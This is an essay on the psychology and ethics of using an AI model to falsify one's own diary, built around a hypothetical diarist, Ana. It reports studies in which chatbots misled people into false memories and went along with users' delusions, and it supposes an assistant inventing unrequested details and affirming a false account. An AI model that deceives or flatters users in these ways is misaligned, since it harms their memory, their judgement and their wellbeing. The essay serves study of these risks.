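If Ana wrote the false entry herself, she would have to recall what happened, choose what to change and check that the rest still made sense. In the doctoral thesis *Do liars come to believe their own lies?*, Li argues that lying takes effort and involves some rehearsal of the truth. That effort would give Ana something to remember. With an assistant, she types one sentence and reads the result, so she probably forms a weaker memory of having made anything up. That is an inference, but a recent experiment shows that using AI makes people worse at remembering where a text came from.

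In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Each time, participants used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy its words, so it was clear who had written what. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording were their own or the AI's.

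| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When they had written a sentence about an AI's idea, they were right only 37.7% of the time, because they usually remembered the idea as their own. Ana's edit belongs in the second row if she came up with the false claim and the assistant worded it. If the assistant suggests the claim ("perhaps you were firm rather than loud?") and she writes it up, the third row fits better.

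Participants also overestimated how well they had done, and in the two mixed conditions they were about as confident in wrong answers about an idea's source as in right ones. When unseen sentences concerned a problem they had worked on, they mistook 39% of them for their own work. An assistant's plausible addition to a diary would also concern a familiar subject, which would make it easier to mistake for the diarist's own writing. But participants judged who had produced an idea, not whether an event had happened, and someone can forget which words an assistant wrote while still knowing that she shouted at her sister.

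The assistant may also add details Ana never supplied. She asks it to take out the shouting, and the new entry has her setting down a cup, lowering her voice and noticing how tired her sister looks. She knows the lowered voice is false because she asked for it, but she may not question the cup. In *Lying on misleading information*, Battista, Otgaar and Mangiulli tested a related situation. Participants read about an accident and answered questions, some of which contained misleading details. One group lied and the other told the truth. Falsely confirming details that others had supplied led to memory errors. Ana does much the same when she saves an entry with the cup in it. Months later, the cup is the sort of concrete detail that makes a scene feel remembered, and she has no memory of inventing it because the assistant did.

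In 2024, researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed 200 people a video of a crime and tested whether misleading questions gave them false memories of it. A control group was asked no misleading questions. The others answered questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot built on a large language model. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the control group was. The figures describe an early generation of chatbots, and the researchers deliberately supplied the misleading questions.

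Their 2025 experiment was closer to ordinary use. After reading an article, 180 people either did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Conversation itself therefore seems to add to the effect of false text, perhaps because people respond to each detail and build on it. In both experiments, the chatbot deceived people who wanted to know the truth. The results have little bearing on the sentence that Ana ordered. They are more relevant to details she did not notice, or to a conversation in which she and the assistant gradually start discussing the revised evening instead of the real one.

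An assistant's agreement could matter more over many conversations than in a single edit. If Ana later mentions the quarrel and the assistant, having read the revised entry, praises her for staying calm, she hears her own invention repeated as someone else's opinion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models this kind of loop using the chat transcripts of 19 people who had experienced relatively severe delusions while using chatbots. In the model, false beliefs grew as user and chatbot influenced each other over long conversations. The users had submitted their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so they are far from a representative sample, and the analysis concerned belief, not memory. The paper gives reason to worry about an assistant that keeps affirming a false account, but it doesn't estimate how often this would affect ordinary diarists.

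### Warnings, labels and images that outlast belief

A warning helps most when it reaches people as they are judging a memory and gives them a reason to doubt it. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues tested two such cues against imagination inflation. Some participants imagined the childhood events through their own eyes. People tend to recall old memories as if watching from outside, so the unusual viewpoint might help them recognize the scene as imagined. Others first rated how plausible the same events were for people in general, so that if an event later felt familiar, they could attribute the familiarity to the questionnaire. Neither cue alone prevented inflation, but people who received both showed none.

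Dudek and Polczyk used the same cues with less clear results. They had also led half of their participants to trust their own memory less. Among the others, confidence in imagined events rose by 0.55 points with cues and 1.14 without. In the group with lowered trust, the cues made no significant difference. The effect of the cues did not differ significantly between the two groups, however, so the study does not establish that they work only on people who trust their own memory. The safer conclusion is that such cues sometimes help but are not dependable.

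People can also unlearn a false memory after it has formed. In *Unringing the bell*, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues first led participants to remember childhood events that never happened. The participants' parents had supplied plausible events, and the researchers presented these as real. At the end of the third interview, the researchers reminded participants that a memory can come from a photo or a relative's story, and explained that people partly reconstruct what they remember. This undid much of the effect. Such a reminder could help Ana too, if somebody gave it to her when she opened the diary. But she would have to doubt her own diary, while the participants only had to doubt what an interviewer had told them about their childhood.

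Over time, the greatest risk is that people will remember the content and forget the warning. Vieira found that participants who repeatedly and truthfully denied having seen a picture of an object were more likely, 48 hours later, to falsely remember seeing it. Each denial presumably made the object more familiar, and that familiarity lasted better than the memory of the denial. Ana might therefore get less protection than she expects from telling herself "that isn't what happened" each time she reads the altered record.

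Nobody has to remember a written label. If the heading "How I wish I had behaved" stays on the entry, Ana will read it along with the text in ten years, even if she has forgotten changing it. The heading is also specific about what is false, so it should work better than the general notice in the MIT image experiment. However, none of these experiments tested a specific label on a person's own diary or after a delay of years.

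Even a clear label may not remove the mental picture that an altered record creates. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, mental pictures remained after participants learned the truth about the doctored videos. In a balloon-ride study that Otgaar and colleagues review, the researchers told participants at the end that the ride was invented. Afterwards, 13% of adults in one experiment and 15% of children in another still remembered the ride but no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call these non-believed memories. Researchers have also produced them by having people imagine simple actions and then challenging their claims to have performed them.

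Ana could reach the same state without first believing the false version. The morning after the quarrel, she may have a vivid picture of herself speaking quietly and know that it is false. The picture is harmless as long as she knows that, but if she forgets where it came from, she may start to believe it. This last step is a plausible guess, because the experiments tested whether an image remains after people stop believing it, but not whether they come to believe it again.

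### Ana after one day, one year and ten years

After one day, Ana knows what she did. People in the experiments could still identify most of their own inventions days later, particularly the elaborate ones, and lying sometimes made them less inclined to believe the false event. Her memory of the quarrel is also far stronger than a student's memory of being six. If she rereads the new entry on the second evening, she will probably recognise the false sentence at once. But she might already be unsure which smaller details came from the assistant, because Zindulka and colleagues' participants often lost track of this within a week.

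There is much less evidence about what people remember after a year. The longest interval in the forced-confabulation results above is eight weeks, and people in that study often accepted whole events they had invented. But those events were about a film, and a quarrel between sisters is more memorable, as is the embarrassment of having a machine rewrite it. If this was Ana's only edit, she may well remember making it. But if she has had the assistant soften an entry every week, she will find it harder to remember each edit. Polage's earlier work found that people who often lied were much more likely to believe their lies than people who seldom lied, though frequent liars may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice.

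None of these experiments had people use AI to falsify their own diaries and then followed them for years, so any conclusion about what Ana will believe after ten years is an inference. People gradually forget where their memories came from, and false memories can appear after weeks. This suggests that Ana will forget she changed the entry unless something reminds her, such as talking about the evening with her sister, keeping the original or finding the old chat. Without a reminder, the diary will be the most detailed account she has. She could then believe it even with a normal memory, since people reasonably trust what they wrote at the time. A false belief seems more likely than a vivid false memory, because she only has to read the entry and accept it. If she never opens the diary, the change may not affect her at all.

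She might also remember at 45 that she used to have an assistant improve her diary after bad days, but not which days. That would protect her from the false entry about the kitchen, but she would have to doubt the honest entries too, including one about an evening when she really did keep her voice down.

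## What people gain and lose by changing their records

Ana is ashamed of last night, and writing a gentler diary entry might ease her shame straight away, though it could mislead her later. Nobody seems to have measured how people feel after falsifying their own diaries, so the evidence on benefits comes from related activities, such as editing family photos or imagining that a painful event went differently.

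### Photos that match the feeling

In the closest study, Wu and colleagues had people edit photos of their own lives. Twelve adults in Australia, aged 24 to 56, each brought three photos that mattered to them, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. They could use an AI image model to edit each photo up to four times, once for each of four purposes: to better reflect how they had felt at the time, to prepare the photo for showing to others, to prepare it for framing, and to match their memory of the event. They then discussed the results in an interview.

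Participants skipped 39 of the 144 possible edits, often because the photo already matched their memory or they had no vivid memory to compare it with. The other 105 edits contained 133 requests, which the researchers sorted by purpose.

| Purpose of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the mood | 29 |
| Make the story clearer to other people | 25 |
| Change someone's appearance | 22 |
| Remove distractions | 17 |
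| Add a reminder that was not in the photo | 14 |
| Bring the photo closer to the participant's memory | 10 |
| Add something artistic or symbolic | 10 |
| Improve technical quality | 6 |

Wu and colleagues write that participants were trying to capture a "felt memory", meaning the event as they had experienced it and now remembered it, including its mood. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but her photo showed an overcast sky, so she added sunshine. Participants rated weather edits 4.75 out of 5 for realness, where 3 meant "the same as the original", so the edited weather seemed more real to them than the weather in the original photos.

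How a day felt in memory helps explain why people make such edits, but it doesn't necessarily make the result honest. A day can be both hot and overcast, so if the woman knew the sky had been grey and added sunshine to convey the heat, she falsified the photo unless she labelled it as edited. If she sincerely remembered a blue sky, she believed she was correcting the photo, though the photo is better evidence about the sky than her memory.

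Most participants were much less willing to change faces. Nine of the 12 distinguished between what they could edit and what they should leave alone, and they usually put faces in the second group. Extending a riverbank or tidying a background left the photo's story intact, but changing a face could make it a picture of someone else. One woman said that an altered face was like "looking at another person".

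The quality of the edits may partly explain this reluctance. Participants made 16 requests to change faces, so they were willing to try, but they rated the results 2.80 for realness, compared with 4.16 for edits to the surroundings. Several Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the model gave them. Two women, however, were pleased with a new smile. People might object less to a tool that borrows a person's real smile from another photo, as Google's does.

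All 12 participants noticed new details or made new associations while editing, and these often brought back events they had forgotten. Four added text such as names, places or dates, which is a form of annotation. Another had the model add a root with a white flower, which nobody will mistake for something that was there, to a photo from a trip that had helped her through a difficult time. But participants spent most of an hour and a half looking at and talking about photos they cared about, and the study had no comparison group to show whether they would have remembered just as much without changing anything.

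Eight participants worried that the edits might change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and the photo showed her wearing the friend's hat. She had the model replace it with her own, then realised that in a few years she might forget the swap. Seven participants noticed that editing had removed useful context. When the same woman had the model remove a crowd from another photo, a landmark on the pier disappeared too, and for a moment she wasn't sure where she had taken the picture.

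Participants gave these impressions on a single day, in a university room, using one image model. The researchers asked them to think of changes, so the study can't show how often people want to make such edits at home. Twelve people are enough to reveal a range of motives but too few to estimate how common each is. No one checked later whether participants felt better or remembered the events differently.

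### Imagining a different ending

Imagery rescripting, a treatment for distressing memories, provides much stronger evidence that people can benefit from changing the past in their imagination. *Imagery rescripting and eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing as treatment for adults* (Boterhoven de Haan, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works for people who experienced trauma in childhood. The patient first recalls the event from the child's point of view and identifies what the child thought, felt and needed. The patient then imagines someone stopping the abuse and looking after the child. In the first six treatment sessions, the therapist enters the imagined scene and intervenes. Later, the patient enters it as an adult, then goes through it again as the child the adult is protecting.

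The trial included 155 adults in Australia, Germany and the Netherlands who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from events before age 16. They received up to 12 sessions of either rescripting or eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), an established therapy in which patients recall a trauma while making eye movements or doing a similar rhythmic task. Eight weeks after treatment, PTSD symptoms had fallen by 1.72 standard deviations with rescripting and 1.73 with EMDR, both very large improvements. Across both groups, 68% of participants no longer met the criteria for PTSD, and only 7.7% dropped out.

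Everyone in the trial received an active treatment, so it can't show how much patients would have improved without one. Some evidence comes from the 92 patients who had to wait for treatment, for about seven weeks on average. Their symptoms didn't change during that time.

The patients felt better after picturing something that never happened, but rescripting differs from Ana's request because it doesn't ask them to accept a false account. They start by recalling what happened, and the therapist tells them when the imagery is about to depart from it, as Ganslmeier, Kunze and colleagues (2022) point out in *The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy*. The new version may be plainly impossible, such as an adult walking into her own childhood. The patient knows the facts throughout, and nobody puts the imagined version into a diary under the original date. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that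 AI-assisted changes to memory might also help people process trauma, though they did not test this.

Ganslmeier and colleagues also tested whether people still remember the facts after rescripting. They put 100 students through a mock job interview, a counting task and a children's song in front of a stern panel. Two days later, all of the students described the experience, and half then rescripted its worst moment. After another week, the rescripting group recalled an average of 40.3 correct details, up from 34.0, while the other group's average hardly changed. Incorrect details stayed at about three in both groups. The rescripting group had listened to a recording of their session, which included a vivid account of the real event, so the extra practice may explain their improvement. After three months, the groups did equally well on specific questions.

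In *When does imagery rescripting become a double-edged sword?*, Aleksic, Reineck and colleagues (2024) tested whether richly imagined details cause more confusion. They showed a violent film to 267 healthy adults, some of whom saw a blurred version that was harder to remember clearly. People told to focus on sights, sounds and other sensations while rescripting later recognised details of the film more accurately, however clear their original memory was. In *Does treating emotional memories come at a price?*, Aleksic, Ehring and colleagues (2025) found that one session of rescripting did not make people worse at recognising details of a stressful event a week later. They knew of no study in which rescripting had distorted memory for facts. All of this evidence comes from healthy volunteers and recent events, so the findings are less certain to hold for patients with decades-old memories.

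Knowing that the scene is invented probably helps make rescripting safer than the guided imagery in the balloon studies. Ganslmeier and colleagues also cite research in which people made fewer errors when they came up with the imagined content themselves. If this also helps protect people during rescripting, an assistant that composes the whole scene could weaken that protection.

For Ana, the nearest equivalent would be to leave last night's entry alone and write a separate text called "How I wish I had behaved". In it, she could imagine pausing the argument or asking her sister for help, without leading her later self to believe she had done so. The trial doesn't show that this would help her, because its patients had PTSD and worked with a trained therapist, while Ana feels guilty about a quarrel.

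### Reconstructed pictures in dementia care

An invented picture may be useful to people with dementia when no real one exists. In reminiscence therapy, carers use photos, objects or music to prompt people to talk about their past, which can lift their mood and support their sense of who they are. But a nursing-home resident may have no photos of the street where they grew up.

Domestic Data Streamers' *Synthetic Memories* (2023) describes a design studio's project to create such images from people's descriptions. One participant was Edward, a 72-year-old Londoner in the early stages of dementia. According to Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care*, the team interviewed him, entered his descriptions into image and video generators, and refined the results with him until he was satisfied. One picture shows him hitchhiking in Spain with a friend, wearing his leather jacket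 and carrying a rucksack.

The studio obscures details such as faces so that people don't mistake the images for photographs. Another article about the project, *Synthetic Memories*, explains that realistic images could distort recollection by adding "false precision". Quartz's *Synthetic memories* adds that the team worked only with people in early dementia, who were better able to understand how the images differ from photos. Both precautions are sensible, but the second excludes the people whom a mistake would affect most. The studio hopes to learn whether such images can slow degenerative diseases, but neither it nor Google reports any clinical results, and Edward's satisfaction is not evidence that the images have this effect.

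In *Rememo*, Seah, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how five care workers in two Singapore nursing homes used an AI tool with 21 residents over two weeks. Residents chose illustrated cards with words such as "playground" or "coffee shop", and the tool turned their choices into a picture, which the care worker checked before using. The staff generated 151 images and printed 50.

The staff reported that residents recalled specific dates, places and people, and talked more. One usually quiet resident began to take part and listen to others. Residents also pointed out where a picture differed from their memory, and some rated the picture 70% to 80% accurate. *RemiHaven* (2025), a study of older adults who had moved away from their home towns, also found that correcting an imperfect image helped people remember more. A wrong picture can therefore be useful if the viewer is able and willing to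 disagree with it. But in the same study, badly mismatched images could confuse people, and very realistic ones could feel intrusive.

Seah and colleagues did not measure mood, memory or wellbeing with clinical tests. One of the five care workers was an author of the study, and six of the 21 residents had no cognitive impairment. Residents with more severe impairment seemed to benefit little. The results suggest that reconstructed pictures can start conversations, but they are not evidence that the pictures improve memory.

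Seah and colleagues argue that such images should support memory, not serve as a record of the truth. This distinction can be hard to maintain after the session. Two of the care workers wanted to collect the prints in "life story books", and staff had already captioned some prints with residents' memories. A grandchild who opens one of these books in ten years could easily mistake the pictures for old family photos. A printed note that AI made the pictures would prevent most of this confusion and barely affect the therapy.

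*Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing* (Meng, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to help older adults with cognitive impairment write memoirs, partly because their memories are often fragmented. An assistant can easily join the fragments with sentences of its own, and the person may be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

### Do people need flattering illusions?

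Ana might answer that nobody sees their own past accurately, and that people are happier for it. Psychologists have debated a version of this claim since 1988, when Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most mentally healthy people see themselves too favourably, overestimate their control and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. Taylor and Brown thought these mild illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

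Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed this in 1994. One difficulty is identifying an illusion, since people who rate themselves above average may be right. Another is that people who tend to give flattering answers will describe both their character and their mood favourably. In 1995, Colvin, Block and David Funder compared people's views of themselves with the judgements of friends and trained examiners. Those who rated themselves more favourably than these judges did tended to have poor social skills, in the judges' view. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer (2001) followed students through university and found that those who overrated their academic ability tended to feel good in the short term, but over the following years their self-esteem fell and they became less engaged with their studies.

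A larger body of later evidence supports part of Taylor and Brown's claim. Michael Dufner and colleagues (2019) combined 299 samples, totalling nearly 127,000 people, and found that those who saw themselves too positively tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. Other people also viewed them more favourably at first, but not after getting to know them well. Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether the error itself was beneficial. Across five studies, how highly people thought of their own abilities explained their well-being better than how much they overestimated those abilities. Ana might therefore gain as much from an honest entry about something she did well as from a false one about the quarrel.

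This research is also hard to apply to a falsified diary, because people believe their illusions. Ana doesn't believe that she kept her voice down, so the new sentence can't give her the benefits of an illusion until she forgets that she made it up. Until then, she might feel relief at no longer seeing the word "shouted", or she might feel worse each time she opens the diary and remembers why it is gone.

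### What the owner can lose

Some personal records are useful because people's memories and moods change. A person with bipolar disorder may log their mood, sleep and medication every day so that they and their psychiatrist can spot the start of an episode. If the person changes three hours of sleep to seven because the lower number looks alarming, the psychiatrist may miss a warning sign or misjudge whether a drug is working. Even asking an assistant to smooth out the style of a rushed, angry entry can do harm, because a clinician might have learned something from the original.

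Memories can change considerably even when nobody alters the records. *Memory Distortion for Traumatic Events* describes a study in which Gulf War veterans reported, one month and two years after their return, whether they had experienced particular events, such as sniper fire. At two years, 88% changed at least one answer, mostly from "no" to "yes". Veterans with more severe symptoms of re-experiencing the war were more likely to add events. Some of the later answers may have been right, since people can remember things they left out at first. A diary from the time could have helped settle which answer was correct, but only if its owner had not altered it.

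People who live with an abusive partner can lose even more. After a reconciliation, someone might ask an assistant to change "he pushed me" to "we argued", and the softer version may feel fair then. If the violence continues, they may later need the original to show others what happened, or to see for themselves that it was not a single bad night. Ganslmeier and colleagues report that lawyers often advise victims to delay trauma therapy until criminal proceedings end, because courts may doubt the memories of someone who has had it. A diary that its owner has secretly rewritten would give a court a much better reason for doubt. But keeping an honest diary on a shared laptop can be dangerous if the partner reads it. Moving the original to a safe place protects the person as rewriting it would, and also preserves the record.

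Ana's own loss would be less dramatic. Suppose she shouts at her sister every few months, usually after a weekend of looking after their father alone. Honest entries could show her the pattern and give her a reason to ask for more help. If she has an assistant tone down each entry, the quarrels will seem to have no cause. She can also learn from the diary without punishing herself. Juliana Breines and Serena Chen (2012) found that students who were encouraged to treat themselves kindly after failing a test spent longer studying for the next one. Ana could write, "I was exhausted, and I'm ashamed of how loud I got," which is kind enough and keeps the information she needs.

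### People at greater risk

The same edit can be more dangerous for someone who has trouble distinguishing what happened from what they fear, hope or imagine. A person developing psychosis might write, "I thought the neighbour was in my flat, but maybe I dreamt it", and the next day ask an assistant to remove the second half because they now sincerely believe the neighbour was there. The edit would leave what looks like a confident eyewitness report and remove their own doubt, which could be one of the most useful things in the diary when they later try to work out what was real.

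An assistant might also encourage the belief. Morrin and colleagues (2025) reviewed reported cases in which chatbots appeared to have validated or amplified users' delusions. Seah and colleagues cite this work as a reason to keep a human therapist in charge of reminiscence sessions. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight language models, each in 16 scripted conversations with a simulated user who gradually developed a delusion. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered no safety intervention, such as suggesting the user get help. They did worse when the user hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it openly.

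That experiment used simulated users and tested models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Neither it nor *The Dynamics of Delusion* shows how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions, and neither involved diary edits. But they do suggest that an assistant's agreement can't count as a check on whether an entry is true. A request to tidy up a diary is also more like a hint than an open statement, so an assistant could easily miss the reason for it.

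People with mania face a different problem, because their judgement of their own past can change with their mood. During an episode, someone may feel that a weaker person wrote last winter's gloomy entries and ask an assistant to make them cheerful. After the episode, they may be so embarrassed that they want to remove every trace of the spending and sleepless nights. The first change would hide their history of depression, and the second would hide the early signs of the next manic episode. The trial of imagery rescripting by Boterhoven de Haan and colleagues offers little reassurance here, because it excluded people with psychotic disorders or type 1 bipolar disorder.

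For people with memory loss, a record may be all that is left of an event. One man in the study by Wu and colleagues added two model houses to a photo taken when he and his wife decided to build a home. He thought the houses might remind him of the decision if he ever developed dementia. They might, if his wife is there to explain them, but if he looks at the photo alone, he may remember the decision correctly and also believe that there were two model houses on the table.

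## Whether a person may deceive their later self

In 1988, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin described a case in which Mary wants to miss an unpleasant meeting three months away. She knows she has a poor memory, so she writes the wrong, later date in her appointment diary. Three months later, she looks the meeting up, believes the date she finds and misses it. Ana is less calculating than Mary, but she could also come to sincerely believe something false because she had put it in her own diary.

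According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception*, some philosophers explain deliberate self-deception by spreading it over time. This avoids two problems. Nobody can consciously believe both that a meeting is on the 3rd and that it isn't, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. For example, Mary knows the right date in March but deliberately writes the wrong one in her diary. By June she has forgotten both the right date and the trick, so she never holds the two beliefs at once. She doesn't have to do anything in between, because she will forget without trying and has good reason to trust her diary.

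In the encyclopedia's own example, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and plants false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads her own forgeries and sincerely believes she is innocent. The deceiver doesn't always need to forget the plan. Someone who sets out to acquire a belief in God because it seems prudent may later remember doing so and conclude that God led her to the truth by an odd route. Ana could similarly remember asking for the edit and decide that she must have been correcting an exaggeration.

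Some philosophers think that planned cases like these lack the inner tension of ordinary self-deception. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that self-deception seems more puzzling than it is because people model it on lying to someone else. On views like his, a father who can't bear to think his daughter is struggling at school may explain away one bad report after another without planning anything. Whether or not Mary's trick is strictly self-deception, she ends up with a false belief that she arranged for herself.

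Mary's intention matters more than the label. She writes the wrong date to mislead herself, while Ana wants to stop feeling ashamed and may not have thought about what she will believe at 45. Many people would judge Mary's act more harshly for that reason. But if someone pointed out the risk to Ana and she went ahead, she could no longer say she hadn't foreseen it.

### Why it might be nobody else's business

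In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. He wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." *Memory Modulation Via Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* describes how "bio-liberals", who think people should be free to use new biomedical techniques on themselves, build on this principle. Mill's principle clearly protects Ana from anyone who would forbid her to edit her diary. But Mill also thought that people may reason and even plead with someone who is making a mistake. His principle limits coercion, so Ana could be within her rights and still be doing something unwise, or even wrong.

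Ana may also burn her diary, as many people have. When the poet Philip Larkin was dying in 1985, he asked for his diaries to be destroyed, and his secretary shredded them. Burning the diary would destroy more information than changing one sentence, but it would leave a gap that Ana could see, which is a reason to allow the burning and not the change. At 45 she would know that she had no record of that year and might ask her sister what happened. With the false entry, she would think she already knew. The difference resembles the one between refusing to answer a question and lying, and most people think that they may refuse far more often than they may lie.

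Another argument is that people are entitled to shape their own life stories. The legal scholar Adam Kolber defends a version of it in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), an article about drugs that weaken painful memories. He points out that memory already selects and reconstructs, and that nobody thinks this natural editing makes people less themselves. He quotes the bioethicist David Wasserman, who suggests that deliberate editing could strengthen someone's identity, because the person would be choosing changes that would otherwise be left to chance.

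This argument supports much of what Ana might want to do. She can decide that the quarrel was a turning point or that it hardly mattered, and that she shouted from fear for her father rather than from spite. These are interpretations, and she is well placed to make them. But she can't decide whether she shouted, because that is a question of fact. And because memory is so unreliable, as Kolber says, she has more reason not to alter the page she wrote that night.

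People don't expect diaries to be strictly accurate. They exaggerate in them, curse their relatives and write "worst day of my life" about a missed train. A sensible person rereading her diary allows for this, so Ana's later self wouldn't take every line literally. But she would probably believe "I kept my voice down", because she would be looking for exaggeration and that line doesn't read like an exaggeration.

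### What Ana owes to Ana at 45

Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat the later self as someone with claims of her own. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character traits that persist over time. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken over the years. Parfit imagined a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy regards that old man much as he would a stranger. Parfit concluded that great imprudence can be morally wrong, because it would be wrong to do the same to another person.

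If Ana lied to a friend about the friend's past, the friend would have a complaint. On Parfit's view, Ana at 45 may have a similar one. She can't consent or object when the assistant rewrites the entry, and afterwards she won't know there is anything to object to.

Ana has a good reply. If she is still the same person at 45, the entry will mislead the person who agreed to it, and if she is someone else, it is odd to call this self-deception. The trouble with the first half of the reply is that people can normally withdraw consent. A patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday, even though she is the same person. Ana can change her mind about the edit only while she remembers making it.

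Kolber raises a more general doubt about duties to oneself. If Ana owes her sister money, her sister can cancel the debt. So if Ana owes herself the truth, she can presumably cancel that debt too, and a duty she can cancel whenever she likes hardly binds her. The argument works well when the person who owes and the person who is owed exist at the same time, but it is weaker across twenty years, because Ana at 45 has the best claim to cancel the debt and can't do so yet.

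Immanuel Kant didn't think anyone could cancel it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he called lying the greatest violation of a person's duty to themselves as a moral being, whether or not it harms anyone, and he included lies people tell only to themselves. One of his examples is a man who doesn't believe in a divine judge but persuades himself that he does, because professing the belief might win him favour. Kant admitted that such lies are hard to explain, since lying seems to require a second person. One possible answer is that, in the case of Mary's appointment diary, the second person is Mary in June.

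Few people now accept a view as strict as Kant's, which allows few exceptions for harmless deception. He also made a more modest claim, that people who are dishonest with themselves tend to become dishonest with others. This is more plausible for someone who rewrites her diary every week than for someone who did it once after a bad night.

A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on any theory of duty or identity, is that people use records to make decisions. Suppose that when Ana is 45, the sisters have to decide who will take in an elderly aunt. Ana rereads her diary from the year of her father's illness, including the false sentence about staying calm even when she was exhausted, and offers to take her aunt in. She might have offered anyway, but with the honest entry she would have known to ask for weekends off. The false sentence leaves all her options open but gives her bad evidence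 for choosing among them.

### Binding and misleading

People often make choices that their later selves have to live with. Ana could sign a 25-year mortgage, have a child or get a tattoo, and any of these would affect her at 45 far more than one sentence in a diary. If her later self's lack of say were enough to make the diary edit wrong, it would make the mortgage wrong too.

Some people limit their own future choices because they don't trust their later judgement. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Correia (2014), in *From Self-Deception to Self-Control*, recommends such precommitment as a defence against judgements distorted by emotion. Arguably, Ana is doing the same when she protects a future reader from a painful page.

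But Ulysses at the mast knows that he can't move, who tied him and why, and he can shout at his crew. A homeowner who regrets her mortgage can complain about it, refinance or sell. Mary in June doesn't protest or look for a way out, because as far as she knows the meeting is next week and she is free to attend. Suppose her job has changed since March and she now badly wants to be there. A binding arrangement would at least have let her discover that it was stopping her.

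Binding one's later self can also be wrong. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. The older man may feel that a stranger has robbed him, and he may have a point. But he can still argue with his wife, and she can decide that the promise was a mistake.

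Misleading one's later self is not always bad. Plenty of people set a clock ten minutes fast so that they will leave on time. The trick works best on mornings when they forget about it, and nobody thinks they have wronged themselves. They still want to be punctual, they can check the time on a phone, and they would laugh if someone reminded them. Ana's edit meets these conditions less well. Her later self may have no other record to check, and it is hard to know whether she would laugh. She quite possibly would laugh about one softened sentence, but would be less likely to if she had relied on it when she took in her aunt, or if she learned that she had been revising her diary for years.

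People can't live without making choices for their later selves, so the mortgage comparison rebuts the objection that Ana's later self never consented, but not the objection that her later self is misinformed.

### The argument over altered memories

Philosophers have argued about nearly the same question since the early 2000s, mostly in relation to drugs. Propranolol, a common heart medicine, seemed able to weaken the extra force that strong emotion gives a memory, if someone took it soon after the event. In its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics accepted that such drugs might help people disabled by trauma, but worried about what would happen if others used them too.

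In one of the report's examples, a man sees a murder and takes the drug to make the memory less painful. He still knows the facts, but they no longer upset him, and if asked, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The Council thought he would in a sense no longer be a witness, because people learn how serious an event was partly from how it feels to remember it. It made a similar point about guilt using Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth, who pushes her husband to murder the king and can't forget it. If a drug cured her torment, she would still be a murderer, but she would lose the conscience she couldn't help having.

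The Council also argued that some memories don't belong only to the person who has them. It asked what the rest of humanity would have lost if every survivor of the Holocaust had numbed their memories. It thought that communities have a duty to remember, which falls unfairly on the people who were there, but it did not conclude that anyone should force survivors to suffer for the benefit of others. What happened in Ana's kitchen is far less serious, but the Council's remark that there can be no forgiveness without truthful memory applies to her too. Ana's sister may be ready to forgive her for shouting, but that will be hard to do if Ana sincerely believes that she never shouted.

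Kolber thinks many of these worries rest on an unexamined preference for the memories people naturally have. He imagines a planet called Dearth, whose inhabitants resemble humans but are less prone to traumatic memories. A new drug would make their memories of terrible events as vivid as ours. Kolber leaves open whether they ought to take it, since it might give them richer lives as well as more suffering, but he thinks most people would agree that nobody should force them to. If so, it is hard to see why humans should have to keep their own vivid memories, unless the objection is really to taking pills. Kolber accepts that people can have duties to remember, for example when a bystander is the only person who saw a rapist's face, but he thinks narrow laws could deal with these cases. Otherwise he defends a "freedom of memory".

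Dearth is a good answer to anyone who thinks that pain is valuable because it is natural. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about Ana's diary, which is about whether what she later believes will be true and would be the same if she had falsified the page by hand. Kolber's freedom of memory may also include protection against other people secretly implanting false memories. Ana's later self would have a strange claim to that protection, since Ana planted the false account herself. Kolber is mostly arguing about what the law should restrict, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think that Ana shouldn't make the edit.

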